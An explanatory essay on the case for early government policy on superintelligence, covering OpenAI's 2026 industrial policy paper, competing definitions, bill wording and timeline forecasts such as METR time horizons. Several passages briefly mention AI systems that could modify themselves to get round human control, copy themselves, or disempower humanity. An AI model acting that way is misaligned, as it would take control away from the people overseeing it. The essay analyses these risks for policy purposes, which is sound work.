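# Forecasts and historical comparisons in the case for early policy on superintelligence

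## What is the argument for acting before superintelligence arrives?

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but some of the companies trying to build it, along with some researchers and campaigners, argue that governments should make policy for it in advance. They base this on forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive and on comparisons with earlier technologies such as electricity, mass production and nuclear weapons.

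OpenAI published a short version of the argument in 2023, with both a forecast and a historical comparison. In *Governance of superintelligence*, three of its leaders, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever (2023), thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. They also expected superintelligence to be more powerful than earlier technologies. In April 2026 the company published a much longer version, the policy paper "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", which is detailed enough to examine premise by premise.

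### Some terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human-level ability across most intellectual tasks. Superintelligence requires greater ability, though writers differ on how much ability each term requires.

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. A careful forecaster gives a probability distribution, with a separate chance for each date, such as 2030 or 2040. Other people usually quote only the median forecast, which is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The Week's *An AI model with superhuman intelligence could soon become reality* reports a 2023 survey in which 2,778 AI researchers, taken together, gave a 50% chance that a system would outperform humans at all tasks by 2047. That figure implies an even chance that this happens later or never, and it is compatible with a fair chance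 that it happens much sooner, though it is easy to misread as a prediction that it will happen in 2047.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress that occurs when AI systems do AI research and build better systems, which then do the research faster. In *Are we close to an intelligence explosion*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, describes the result as superintelligence, not merely AGI. If such an explosion happened, the step from AGI to superintelligence could be short, and governments would get less warning than the earlier pace of progress suggested.

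Economists call a technology general-purpose if people use it across most of the economy, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions. Electricity is the standard example. They use "diffusion" to mean the spread of a technology into use, as distinct from its invention. Diffusion can take time because, for example, a factory can't use electricity from a power station until someone rewires the factory. Superintelligence may therefore arrive on one date and change society on another, and anyone arguing for early policy needs a view on both dates.

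### The four premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Superintelligence may come soon.
2. Its effects will be as large as those of some named past transformation, usually industrialisation.
3. Institutions respond slowly.
4. Acting late costs more than acting early.

The conclusion is that governments should start now, before superintelligence exists and before anyone can observe what it does.

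The case for acting early depends on each of its premises, as removing them one at a time shows. If superintelligence is sixty years away, a government could watch for twenty years before drafting anything, even if the effects would be enormous and legislatures remain slow. If it comes soon but changes about as much as the spreadsheet did, existing agencies could probably cope, and a mistake would do little harm. If governments could pass and enforce a good law within a month, they would do better to wait until they could see the problem they were legislating about. And if a tax in 2040 could repair everything that went wrong in the 2030s, slow institutions would be an annoyance but not a reason to hurry. In each case, somebody might still want the same policies for other reasons, but they would no longer be urgent.

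The argument for acting early rests on two premises, that superintelligence may come soon and that institutions are slow. Every policy has a lead time, the time between starting work on it and its taking effect. Suppose a new tax takes five years from first draft to first payment, and a forecaster gives superintelligence a 30% chance of arriving within five years and a 50% chance within eight. A government that starts today has a 30% chance of being late, and waiting three years raises that to 50%. How much the extra 20 percentage points matter depends on how large the effects are and how hard they are to repair afterwards. The argument holds even if the median forecast is not near, as long as the chance of an early arrival is too large to ignore.

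People who make this argument also assume, usually without stating it, that governments can do something useful about a technology they have not seen. OpenAI appeals to history to support this assumption.

### How OpenAI fills in the premises

OpenAI released the 13-page paper on 6 April 2026. According to Goldman's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026), OpenAI's global affairs team wrote it, and the company says its researchers helped develop the ideas. The web page that introduces the paper, OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), describes the proposals as "intentionally early and exploratory". By June the company had received more than 400 responses.

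OpenAI writes that the transition to superintelligence is "already underway", as quoted in The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*. It defines superintelligence as AI that outperforms the smartest humans even when those humans have AI to help them. The evidence is the length of the tasks that AI can do. Leading systems have gone from tasks that take a person minutes to tasks that take hours, and if progress continues, they will take on projects that now take people months.

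METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, has measured this kind of progress. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, it timed people on a set of software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI models. It then calculated each model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The horizon was about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, a leading model in 2025, and the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. A programmer's review of the paper puts the horizon at two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and around 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in later tests.

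A working month is about 167 hours, or some 91 times o3's horizon. Reaching it would take six and a half doublings, or a little under four years at seven months each. The step from hours to months in OpenAI's paper therefore continues a measured trend. This projection assumes that the trend holds and, as METR's researchers cautioned, that results on their test tasks carry over to real software work. A model with a one-month horizon would also still fail half the time on tasks of that length, so it would be some way from a system that an employer could leave alone for a month.

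Later evidence from OpenAI is consistent with this. In September 2026 its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that AI agents could perform some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. But Fortune (2026) reported, using the company's figures, that when agents succeeded at tasks lasting four to eight hours, a person had stepped in at least once in over half the cases.

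The possibility of an intelligence explosion strengthens the timing premise. In OpenAI's *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (2026), a panel discussion from the day of the paper's release, the speakers gave March 2028 as the official goal for an automated AI researcher. One of them said that such a system would be disruptive in itself because it could do advanced intellectual work, and that it might also speed up everything that came after it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, cautioned on the same panel, "We may hit some wall." The paper also includes a caveat, quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Calls for New Industrial Policy as Superintelligence Era Approaches*: "No one knows exactly how this transition will unfold."

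OpenAI uses American history to indicate how large the effects of superintelligence could be. In a passage that Gardels quotes at length in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, it points to the Progressive Era, a period of reform in the early 1900s, and the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's programmes during the Great Depression of the 1930s. Electricity, the combustion engine and mass production had changed how people lived and worked, and OpenAI credits both periods with updating the social contract in response, through labour protections, safety standards, social safety nets and wider access to education. It writes that the transition to superintelligence "will require an even more ambitious form of industrial policy", meaning deliberate government action to shape the economy. This implies that the change will be at least as big as the one the New Deal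 addressed.

The historical comparison also supports an assumption that the argument leaves unstated, that policy can work. In OpenAI's account, "democratic societies can respond to technological upheaval with ambition". This is separate from the claim that AI will be as important as electricity. AI might be that important and still be much harder to govern, or the New Deal might be a good model for a change that turns out smaller than OpenAI expects. Readers can check whether the reforms followed the technologies in the way the passage implies by comparing their dates.

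Of the four premises, OpenAI states the one about slow institutions most plainly. "Unless policy keeps pace with technological change," it writes in a line quoted by CFO Dive, the institutions and safety nets that people need for the transition "could fall behind". Elsewhere it writes that new technologies can create opportunities and risks that "existing institutions aren't equipped to manage". This is a slightly different problem, because an institution that acts quickly can still have the wrong powers. OpenAI argues both for starting early, which depends on institutions being slow, and for building new institutions, which depends on existing ones having the wrong powers.

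Outside specialists mostly granted this premise, including some with doubts about the company. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank who called OpenAI "the most interested party" in the debate, told Goldman that governments are behind and that most still treat AI as a technology problem when it is a structural economic one. Soribel Feliz, a former adviser in the US Senate, complained that little in the paper was new. She had sat through nine Senate sessions on AI policy in 2023 and 2024 where "all of this was said". Her complaint is also fairly good evidence for the premise, because she went on to describe a gap between naming solutions and building mechanisms to achieve them.

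The closest sentence to an argument against delay is one quoted by The Decoder, in which OpenAI writes that the choices people make soon will affect who gets AI's benefits and who bears its risks "for decades to come". Strictly, this is a claim that early choices last. It shows that acting late is worse only if whatever takes hold without a policy will be hard to undo, for instance because the people who gained from it will defend it. Altman gave a different reason on the panel. He said that the more time the public and its leaders have to debate ideas before they must decide, the more likely they are to decide well. By that reasoning, delay does harm even if nothing becomes permanent, because a rushed government makes worse law. Five months later Lehane put the premise more bluntly than the paper had, saying that "the greater risk now is waiting too long" to take a first step.

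### What OpenAI proposes

OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* lists twenty proposals in two groups, eleven on the economy and nine on safety and accountability. Most of the detail is about the United States.

The boldest economic idea is a Public Wealth Fund, which would invest in AI companies and other firms that adopt AI. It could pay the returns directly to citizens, including those who own no shares. The paper leaves policymakers and AI companies to work out the financing, but Gardels notes that Altman has elsewhere proposed that companies above a certain valuation hand over shares worth 2.5% of their market value each year. The harm from delay is perhaps easiest to see with this proposal, since a fund that buys in after AI companies have grown gives citizens less of the growth.

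Programmes such as Social Security, the US public pension system, depend heavily on taxes on wages, and AI could shrink the share of income that people earn as wages. OpenAI therefore suggests relying more on taxes on capital, through higher taxes on capital gains for the wealthiest, on corporate income or on sustained returns from AI, and possibly through taxes related to automated labour. It would combine any increases with incentives for firms to keep and retrain workers.

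For people who lose work, the company wants to get existing programmes in good order first, then add support that adjusts automatically. When measures of job displacement cross a preset threshold, unemployment benefits, cash payments, wage insurance and training support would expand, and they would shrink again once conditions settled. This design suits the four premises because legislators do the slow work early, but the extra support begins only if the disruption occurs. One speaker on OpenAI's panel said that many of the measures were meant as responses to disruption and might themselves be too disruptive in today's economy. But the panel wanted portable benefits, which would follow workers from job to job, regardless of whether the disruption occurs.

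Employers and unions would first run trials of a 32-hour or four-day week at full pay, holding output and service levels constant. If a trial succeeded, the hours saved could become a permanently shorter week, paid leave that workers can bank, or a mix of the two.

OpenAI's proposed safety rules apply much more narrowly, with audits before and after release for a small number of highly capable models that could pose national security risks. Companies would report incidents and near misses to a public authority, much as airlines do. Governments would prepare "containment playbooks" for dangerous systems that are hard to recall, such as published models or models that copy themselves. Other proposals include a "right to AI" (affordable access for everyone), a faster build-out of the electricity grid, and an international network of AI institutes.

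### Altman's interview with Axios

Altman made the case in person to the news site Axios on the day the paper came out. Allen and VandeHei (2026) report in *Sam's superintelligence New Deal* that he said superintelligence is so close and so disruptive that America needs a new social contract on the scale of the Progressive Era and the New Deal. His argument depends on both the timing and the size of the disruption, and he uses the historical comparison to show the size. He also listed the dangers of acting slowly or not at all: widespread job loss, cyberattacks, social upheaval, and machines that people cannot control.

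The interview gives a much earlier deadline for acting than the paper does. Altman named cyberattacks and biological attacks as the two most immediate threats. He thought a world-shaking cyberattack in 2026 was "totally possible" and expected significant cyber threats within a year. By September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), was writing in *An Alien Mind* that models were "becoming superhuman in their ability to break in and out of computer systems". On biology, Altman said that terrorist groups using AI to try to create new pathogens was no longer a theoretical worry, or soon would not be. Neither threat requires superintelligence, so someone who thinks it is decades away could still accept this part of the case. However, this part supports defences against particular attacks far better than it supports a wealth fund or a new tax system.

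Altman was relaxed about the proposals, telling Axios, "Some will be good. Some will be bad." The urgency he expressed was about starting the debate.

Other people use the same four premises to support different policies. Lehane now asks Congress to require testing of the most capable models, and Pachocki hopes that companies will slow down voluntarily until they share safety standards. Some campaigners want governments to ban the development of superintelligence.

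## What counts as superintelligence?

Anyone who wants to ban superintelligence or forecast its arrival has to decide what counts as superintelligence. People have offered definitions for about sixty years. They mostly agree that the AI has to outperform humans, but disagree about which humans, by how much and at how many things.

### From one clever person to a whole research field

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote the earliest well-known definition of superintelligence in 1965. His "ultraintelligent machine" could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good expected an intelligence explosion to follow. A machine that was superb at AI research but useless at law or poetry would not meet his definition, though it might also start an intelligence explosion.

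In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. This excludes a machine that is brilliant at mathematics but has no judgement. Bostrom also excluded companies and the scientific community, partly because nobody can hold a real-time conversation with them. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines the term more loosely as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest.

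Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind used percentiles to define levels of AI performance in "Levels of AGI" (2023). A "Competent" system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile, a "Virtuoso" the 99th, and a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. They rate generality separately, so a program that beats everyone at chess is superhuman but narrow. They define superintelligence as superhuman performance across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Unlike definitions that require a system to be far better than people, this one would include a system only slightly better than the best person at each task.

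OpenAI's April 2026 definition, quoted in Patheos' *OpenAI's Proposed "Industrial Policy"*, strengthens the human side of the comparison by giving the smartest humans AI assistance, but it doesn't specify which AI. If they use last year's model, the standard is demanding but clear. If they use the system being tested, a person can give it each question and copy its answer, so the system wins only when the person's involvement makes the result worse. The definition also doesn't specify how many kinds of task the AI must win at.

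*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), points out that humans could in principle match any superintelligence by building one first and then asking it. Its definition therefore limits the humans to the technology of 2010. A superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with that technology, and it must do so in a tenth of the time or less, for virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. A group that size is about as large as a whole research field or a large corporation, which Bostrom had refused to count as intellects.

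They also considered a "human obsolescence" test, under which a system is superintelligent once adding a large group of humans to it makes practically no difference. This is close to the strict reading of OpenAI's sentence. They set the test aside because it is an even higher bar and could lead readers to think, mistakenly, that people would no longer matter. People would still be needed to get results that people find worthwhile. Their definition of AGI is far below their bar for superintelligence, since it only requires a system to match the median human on most cognitive tasks. A system at expert level in every area would fall between the two, though they concede that it would arguably be a form of superintelligence as well.

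### Intelligence as a number

These definitions treat intelligence as something that a machine can have more or less of. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are also among the DeepMind report's authors, turned that idea into a formula in 2007:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here π is the agent whose intelligence the formula measures, and μ is an environment, such as a maze, a game or a job, that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate. V is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates μ, so it is smaller for simpler environments. Each environment has a weight of 2 to the power −K(μ), which is 1/1,024 if the shortest program is 10 bits long and about one in a million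 if it is 20 bits. Σ adds up the weighted rewards over every environment in E. The total, Υ, is the agent's intelligence, defined as its average performance over every computable task, with simple tasks counting most.

Nobody can compute this score. The list of environments is infinite, and K is the bigger obstacle. To be sure that a program is the shortest one that works, a researcher would have to know what every shorter program does, and some of those run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will stop. A researcher can therefore show that an environment needs at most 500 bits by writing a 500-bit program, but has no general way to show that a shorter program wouldn't work. Genewein and colleagues use the measure only as theoretical background, to describe AGI and superintelligence as regions on a continuum with a perfect agent, which is also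 uncomputable, at the top.

Brock (2026) objects in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts. He has a point when systems have different strengths. If one is better at proofs and another at conversation, which scores higher depends on how the two skills are weighted, and someone could reasonably weight them differently. But a system that does better in every environment scores higher under any positive weights. Definitions that require superiority at virtually all tasks come close to that case, so they don't need intelligence to be a single quantity, although claims that a machine is "twice as intelligent" do.

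### The forecasters' milestones

Forecasters need events they can put a date on. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model from a group that forecasts AI progress, mostly uses narrower milestones instead of the term AGI.

An automated coder is an AI system that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. To qualify, it must let the company work as fast without human coders as it would with human coders and no AI, while using no more than 5% of the company's computing power.

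A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can do this and also matches the best human researcher in research taste, which is skill at choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe the same threshold as the point where a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI ones than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. A SAR needs to be good only at AI research, but that is the work that could set off an intelligence explosion.

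Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The 2025 version of the definition required only that it be at least as good as them, and included a test of whether the system could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. The system doesn't have to do all the jobs at once, because there might not be enough computers.

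The AI Futures Project defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds the best humans by at least twice as much as they exceed the median professional. It measures these differences in standard deviations, a statistical unit of distance from the average. If the best person is one in a thousand, that person is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, and superintelligence starts at 9.3. On a bell curve, about one person in a hundred billion billion would reach that level by chance. The definition is precise, but nobody could check it against actual people, and it depends on treating ability as a quantity in the way that Brock disputes.

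### Definitions by effect

AI can also be defined by its effect on the world rather than its abilities. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of 101 definitions for 69 terms, puts such definitions in a separate category. The best-known example is transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society would match or exceed that of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

Defining transformative AI by its effects avoids many arguments about what intelligence is, but it makes the historical comparison part of the term's meaning. "Transformative AI will change society as much as industrialisation did" is then true by definition, and would remain true if nobody ever built any. It therefore can't count as evidence for the second premise of the case for early policy, that the effects of superintelligence will be that large. We would still need evidence about whether any AI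 that people build will fit the definition.

Forecasts with dates can obscure the difference between what AI can do and how much it changes society. According to the AI Futures Project, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast transformative AI in 2020, with a median of 2050, by estimating how much computing power it would take to train something like a human brain. This method estimates when AI will reach a level of ability, but not whether AI with that ability would remake society. Genewein and colleagues define AGI by ability, so they can leave that question open. They allow that AGI may turn out to be a "normal technology" with effects no larger than those of the internet or smartphones.

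Definitions based on AI's effects are also awkward triggers for policy. A government that waited until AI's impact had matched that of the industrial revolution would be certain it had transformative AI, but it would have no time left to prepare.

### Could a regulator apply the definitions in bills?

Legislators need wording that an official can apply to a particular system. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* describes a common failure, "governance misspecification", in which a law regulates a proxy for what legislators care about and the proxy stops matching it. In the 1990s, for example, US export controls set the threshold for a "high-performance computer" at 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers improved so fast that the government had to update the figure six times within a decade.

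The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, has both a numerical threshold and a definition in words. An AI system is "advanced" if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations. "Artificial superintelligence" is AI that has all of the following characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

- It can work autonomously for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
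- It can match or exceed human performance across most domains or tasks.
- It can potentially modify itself in ways that could plausibly get round human control.

An official could apply the bill's computing threshold immediately, because companies know roughly how much computing power they use. The definition of superintelligence would be much harder to apply. It is unclear how long a long stretch is or which humans the AI has to match, and lawyers would argue for years over "potentially" and "could plausibly". But the vagueness does limited damage in this bill, because the duty to take part in government testing, with fines of at least $1 million a day, depends on the computing threshold. The definition is mainly a guide to what the Department of Energy should watch for.

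The threshold of 10²⁶ operations has the same weakness as the 1990s threshold. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a system that once took 10²⁶ operations would take about a twenty-seventh as many after three years, well below the threshold. The energy secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

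The wording matters far more in a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, because the bill would ban superintelligence outright, with up to 20 years in prison for violations. According to its summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill covers AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. According to the Associated Press report *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), the AI has to exceed human cognitive ability. The phrase in a statement from Sanders's office, quoted in Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’*, is "surpass human intelligence".

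Whether AI must match or exceed human abilities is a large ambiguity for a criminal law, because that is roughly the difference between AGI and superintelligence. "A broad range" is also a weaker condition than the "most" in the Senate bill. The summary's alternative criterion covers AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. This is closer to what the sponsors fear, but nobody can test for it directly, so a regulator would have to infer it from lesser abilities such as hacking.

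Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up. This would require a scale as well as a threshold, and the scale would have to keep working above human level, where there are no people to compare the AI with.

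### A hard case: theorems and guesses

The AI systems of late 2026 are a good test of all these definitions because their abilities are so uneven. Genewein and colleagues list some of the year's results in mathematics. AI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force is applied. It also proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum speed-ups, in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify. OpenAI's systems produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch.

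Yet leading systems still guess when they don't know a fact, whereas a careful expert would admit it or look it up. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* calls such systems "spikey" because they can outperform the smartest people at some of the hardest intellectual contests and still have serious weaknesses. Genewein and colleagues mention continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as other weaknesses.

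These facts are consistent because a system working in mathematics can try a thousand arguments, most of them bad, and submit one that passes a checker. There is no such checker for diagnosing a patient's unusual rash, so nothing filters out a bad guess.

| Definition | Do these systems meet it? | What is missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Good (1965) | No | Far surpassing everyone at all intellectual activities |
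| Bostrom (1998, 2014) | No | Superiority in nearly every field, including general wisdom in the 1998 version |
| Morris and colleagues' superhuman general level | No, though arguably superhuman in parts of mathematics | Beating everyone across a wide range of tasks, and knowing when to ask for help |
| OpenAI (April 2026) | Perhaps, in parts of mathematics | How many tasks count, and which AI the humans may use |
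| Google DeepMind (2026) | No | Beating very large groups of experts at virtually everything |
| Legg–Hutter measure | No verdict possible | A score that someone can compute, and a threshold |
| Transformative AI | Too early to tell | Effects on the scale of the industrial revolution |
| Automated coder | Theorems don't settle it | A company that removes its coders without slowing down |
| SAR | Not yet | The research taste of the best human researchers |
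| TED-AI | No | Beating top experts in nearly every field |
| Senate bill (2025) | Arguable | The meaning of "long stretches", "potentially" and "plausibly" |
| Sanders–Casar summary (2026) | Yes, if read literally | Nothing, since the systems match people at a broad range of tasks |

Most of the failures in the table come from a lack of breadth, so proving another hundred theorems would change very little. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) proposes a score that penalizes narrow systems. It rates a system from 0 to 1 on ten abilities, such as planning and memory, and combines the ratings with a geometric mean, which multiplies them instead of adding them. With equal weights, a system with nine perfect ratings and a 0.01 would get 0.90 from an ordinary average but only 0.63 from a geometric mean. Someone still has to choose the abilities and weights,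 and Chojecki demonstrates the scale on synthetic data.

Breadth may also be the wrong thing for a government to wait for, since the cyberattacks that Altman warned about don't require it.

### How the definition moves the date

By the loosest definitions, AGI has already arrived. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" just before telling reporters "Welcome to the AGI era". A Chinese commentary, Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), compares four definitions of AGI, based on economic value, learning efficiency, a profile of cognitive abilities and the speeding up of research, and finds that the same model qualifies as AGI under some of them but not others. A literal reading of the Sanders–Casar summary would imply that even superintelligence already exists.

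The stricter definitions give later dates. Lifland and colleagues expect a SAR in 2027 and give TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Superintelligence as DeepMind defines it should come later than TED-AI, because it has to beat whole research fields, not just their best members. On the strict reading of OpenAI's definition, the threshold rises whenever the AI that helps the humans improves.

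The required reliability also matters, but most definitions omit it. Huxiu reports that GPT-6 can work independently for 12 hours at a 50% success rate but for only 70 minutes at 80%, about a tenth as long. If both figures double every seven months, the pace METR measured for the 50% figure, requiring 80% instead of 50% delays any given milestone by about two years.

The wording of a question can change the forecast date even when the meaning hardly changes, so one survey can support both a near date and a distant one. The 2023 survey of AI researchers that gave 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task also included a question about when all human occupations would become fully automatable. The AI Futures Project gives the median answer to that question as 2116. A machine that is better than people at every task could presumably do every job, so the second date should be no later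 than the first, but it is 69 years later.

The choice of definition matters more if AI improves slowly after the early milestones. In some of the AI Futures Project's simulations, going from a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) to superintelligence takes months, while in others the acceleration dies down until more computing power is available. A government that picks the wrong definition loses little time if the transition takes months, but its policy could come years too early or too late if progress is slow.

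## When do forecasters expect it, and how do they work out the dates?

Published forecasts range from 2027 to after 2100. Most of the early dates come from small groups that measure how fast AI is improving and extend the trend, usually with an allowance for AI speeding up its own development. Surveys and panels, which collect the judgements of many people, produce most of the late dates. Part of the gap exists because the two groups often forecast different events.

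### Extending the growth of computing power

The simplest method is to find something that has grown steadily and assume that it will go on growing. Computing power suits this well. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind multiply three yearly growth rates:

$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25$$

The computing power that a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. Spending on AI hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year over the last decade, and better algorithms add a threefold gain each year. Multiplying the three rates gives about 11-fold yearly growth in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Genewein and colleagues round this down to tenfold.

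At that rate, effective compute grows a thousandfold in three years and ten-billionfold in ten. But the inputs are uncertain, and errors in them compound each year. Some estimates put the gain from algorithms at sixfold a year, which would double the yearly growth factor to 22.5. If spending on hardware stopped growing instead, the factor would be 4.5, and effective compute would grow about 3.4-million-fold in ten years, roughly three thousand times less than at the original rate.

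None of this gives a date for superintelligence, because nobody knows how much ability a given amount of effective compute produces. If every tenfold increase in effective compute added 10 points to a system's score on some test, tenfold growth each year would bring steady but unspectacular progress of 10 points a year. If ability instead grew in proportion to effective compute, it would multiply by ten every year. Genewein and colleagues think either could be true, or anything in between.

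An intelligence explosion would be faster than both, because the growth rate would rise. Mathematically, such a curve reaches infinity on a particular day, but in practice something would run out first and the curve would flatten into an S. Nobody knows where it would flatten. Genewein and colleagues add that this kind of growth magnifies small uncertainties so much that a median date may not help with decisions. They think it equally possible that current methods will reach their limits by the end of the decade.

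Researchers can at least check which curve fits the past. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of AI ability and tested how well each curve predicted held-back results. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. So a straight line through the older data would probably give dates that are too late, at least for the kinds of task these measures cover.

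### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project tries to link effective compute to ability. Its forecasters estimate how much effective compute an automated coder (AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff) would need. They then simulate how fast research would go once AI does the coding, and use the simulation to estimate when the later milestones would arrive.

The forecasters first used METR's time horizons to set the requirement for an automated coder. A time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete at a given success rate. A forecaster picks the horizon long enough to replace human coders, then counts the doublings needed to reach it. The choice of horizon matters a lot. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that in April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo cut his required horizon from three years to one, at an 80% success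 rate, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He put the doubling time at four months, so this change alone would bring his date forward by about six months.

By August the same forecasters, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), acknowledged "huge weaknesses" in the method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They wrote that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree strongly about whether the doublings will keep getting faster. The forecasters added two other ways to set the requirement, one using AI companies' revenue and the other using coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They prefer coding uplift.

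The forecasters assume that the extra speed from AI grows exponentially. They calculate it as the uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift stood at 2x, that the extra speed doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to 20x. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. Starting in August 2026, that gives May 2028.

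The result is very sensitive to the doubling time. Here is a simpler case, in which uplift has to rise from 2x to 9x:

| Uplift | Uplift minus 1 | If it doubles every 6 months | If it doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1 | now | now |
| 3x | 2 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 5x | 4 | 12 months | 24 months |
| 9x | 8 | 18 months | 36 months |

If we count from December 2026, the first doubling time gives a date of June 2028 and the second gives December 2029. A government that needs three years of lead time would miss the first date and just meet the second.

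The doubling time is uncertain. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, surveyed its staff, and their reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. If those reports are accurate, the extra speed doubled about every two months. Lifland and colleagues raised this estimate to about three and a half months because one of the models involved was unusually strong for its date. Kokotajlo chose five months, deferring to more cautious colleagues. METR's study of developers had found an uplift of only 1.04x to 1.2x, but METR thinks that is too low because the people who found AI most useful were less willing to take part.

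In August the three forecasters gave these dates for an automated coder, on the condition that development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

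Their 10% dates are within five months of each other, but their 90% dates are forty years apart, even though they share a model and most of their evidence. Long tails like Lifland's make sense if progress depends on spending that can't grow 2.5-fold a year for ever. If AI can't do most of the research by the time spending levels off, later gains will come much more slowly.

### METR's study of Anthropic

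In November 2026 METR published the best evidence so far on whether AI is already speeding up AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power and headcount, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free.

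The main measurement is an Anthropic version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. A chart in 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, shows the score rising by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since. METR calculated that progress was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

That interval covers only statistical noise. When METR varied its method, for instance in how it estimated the difficulty of the test questions, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic is improving its models at around twice the old rate on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

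METR also guessed that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI. That share of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would be making progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. The researchers thought that other causes had played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

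Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers go faster. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the matter.

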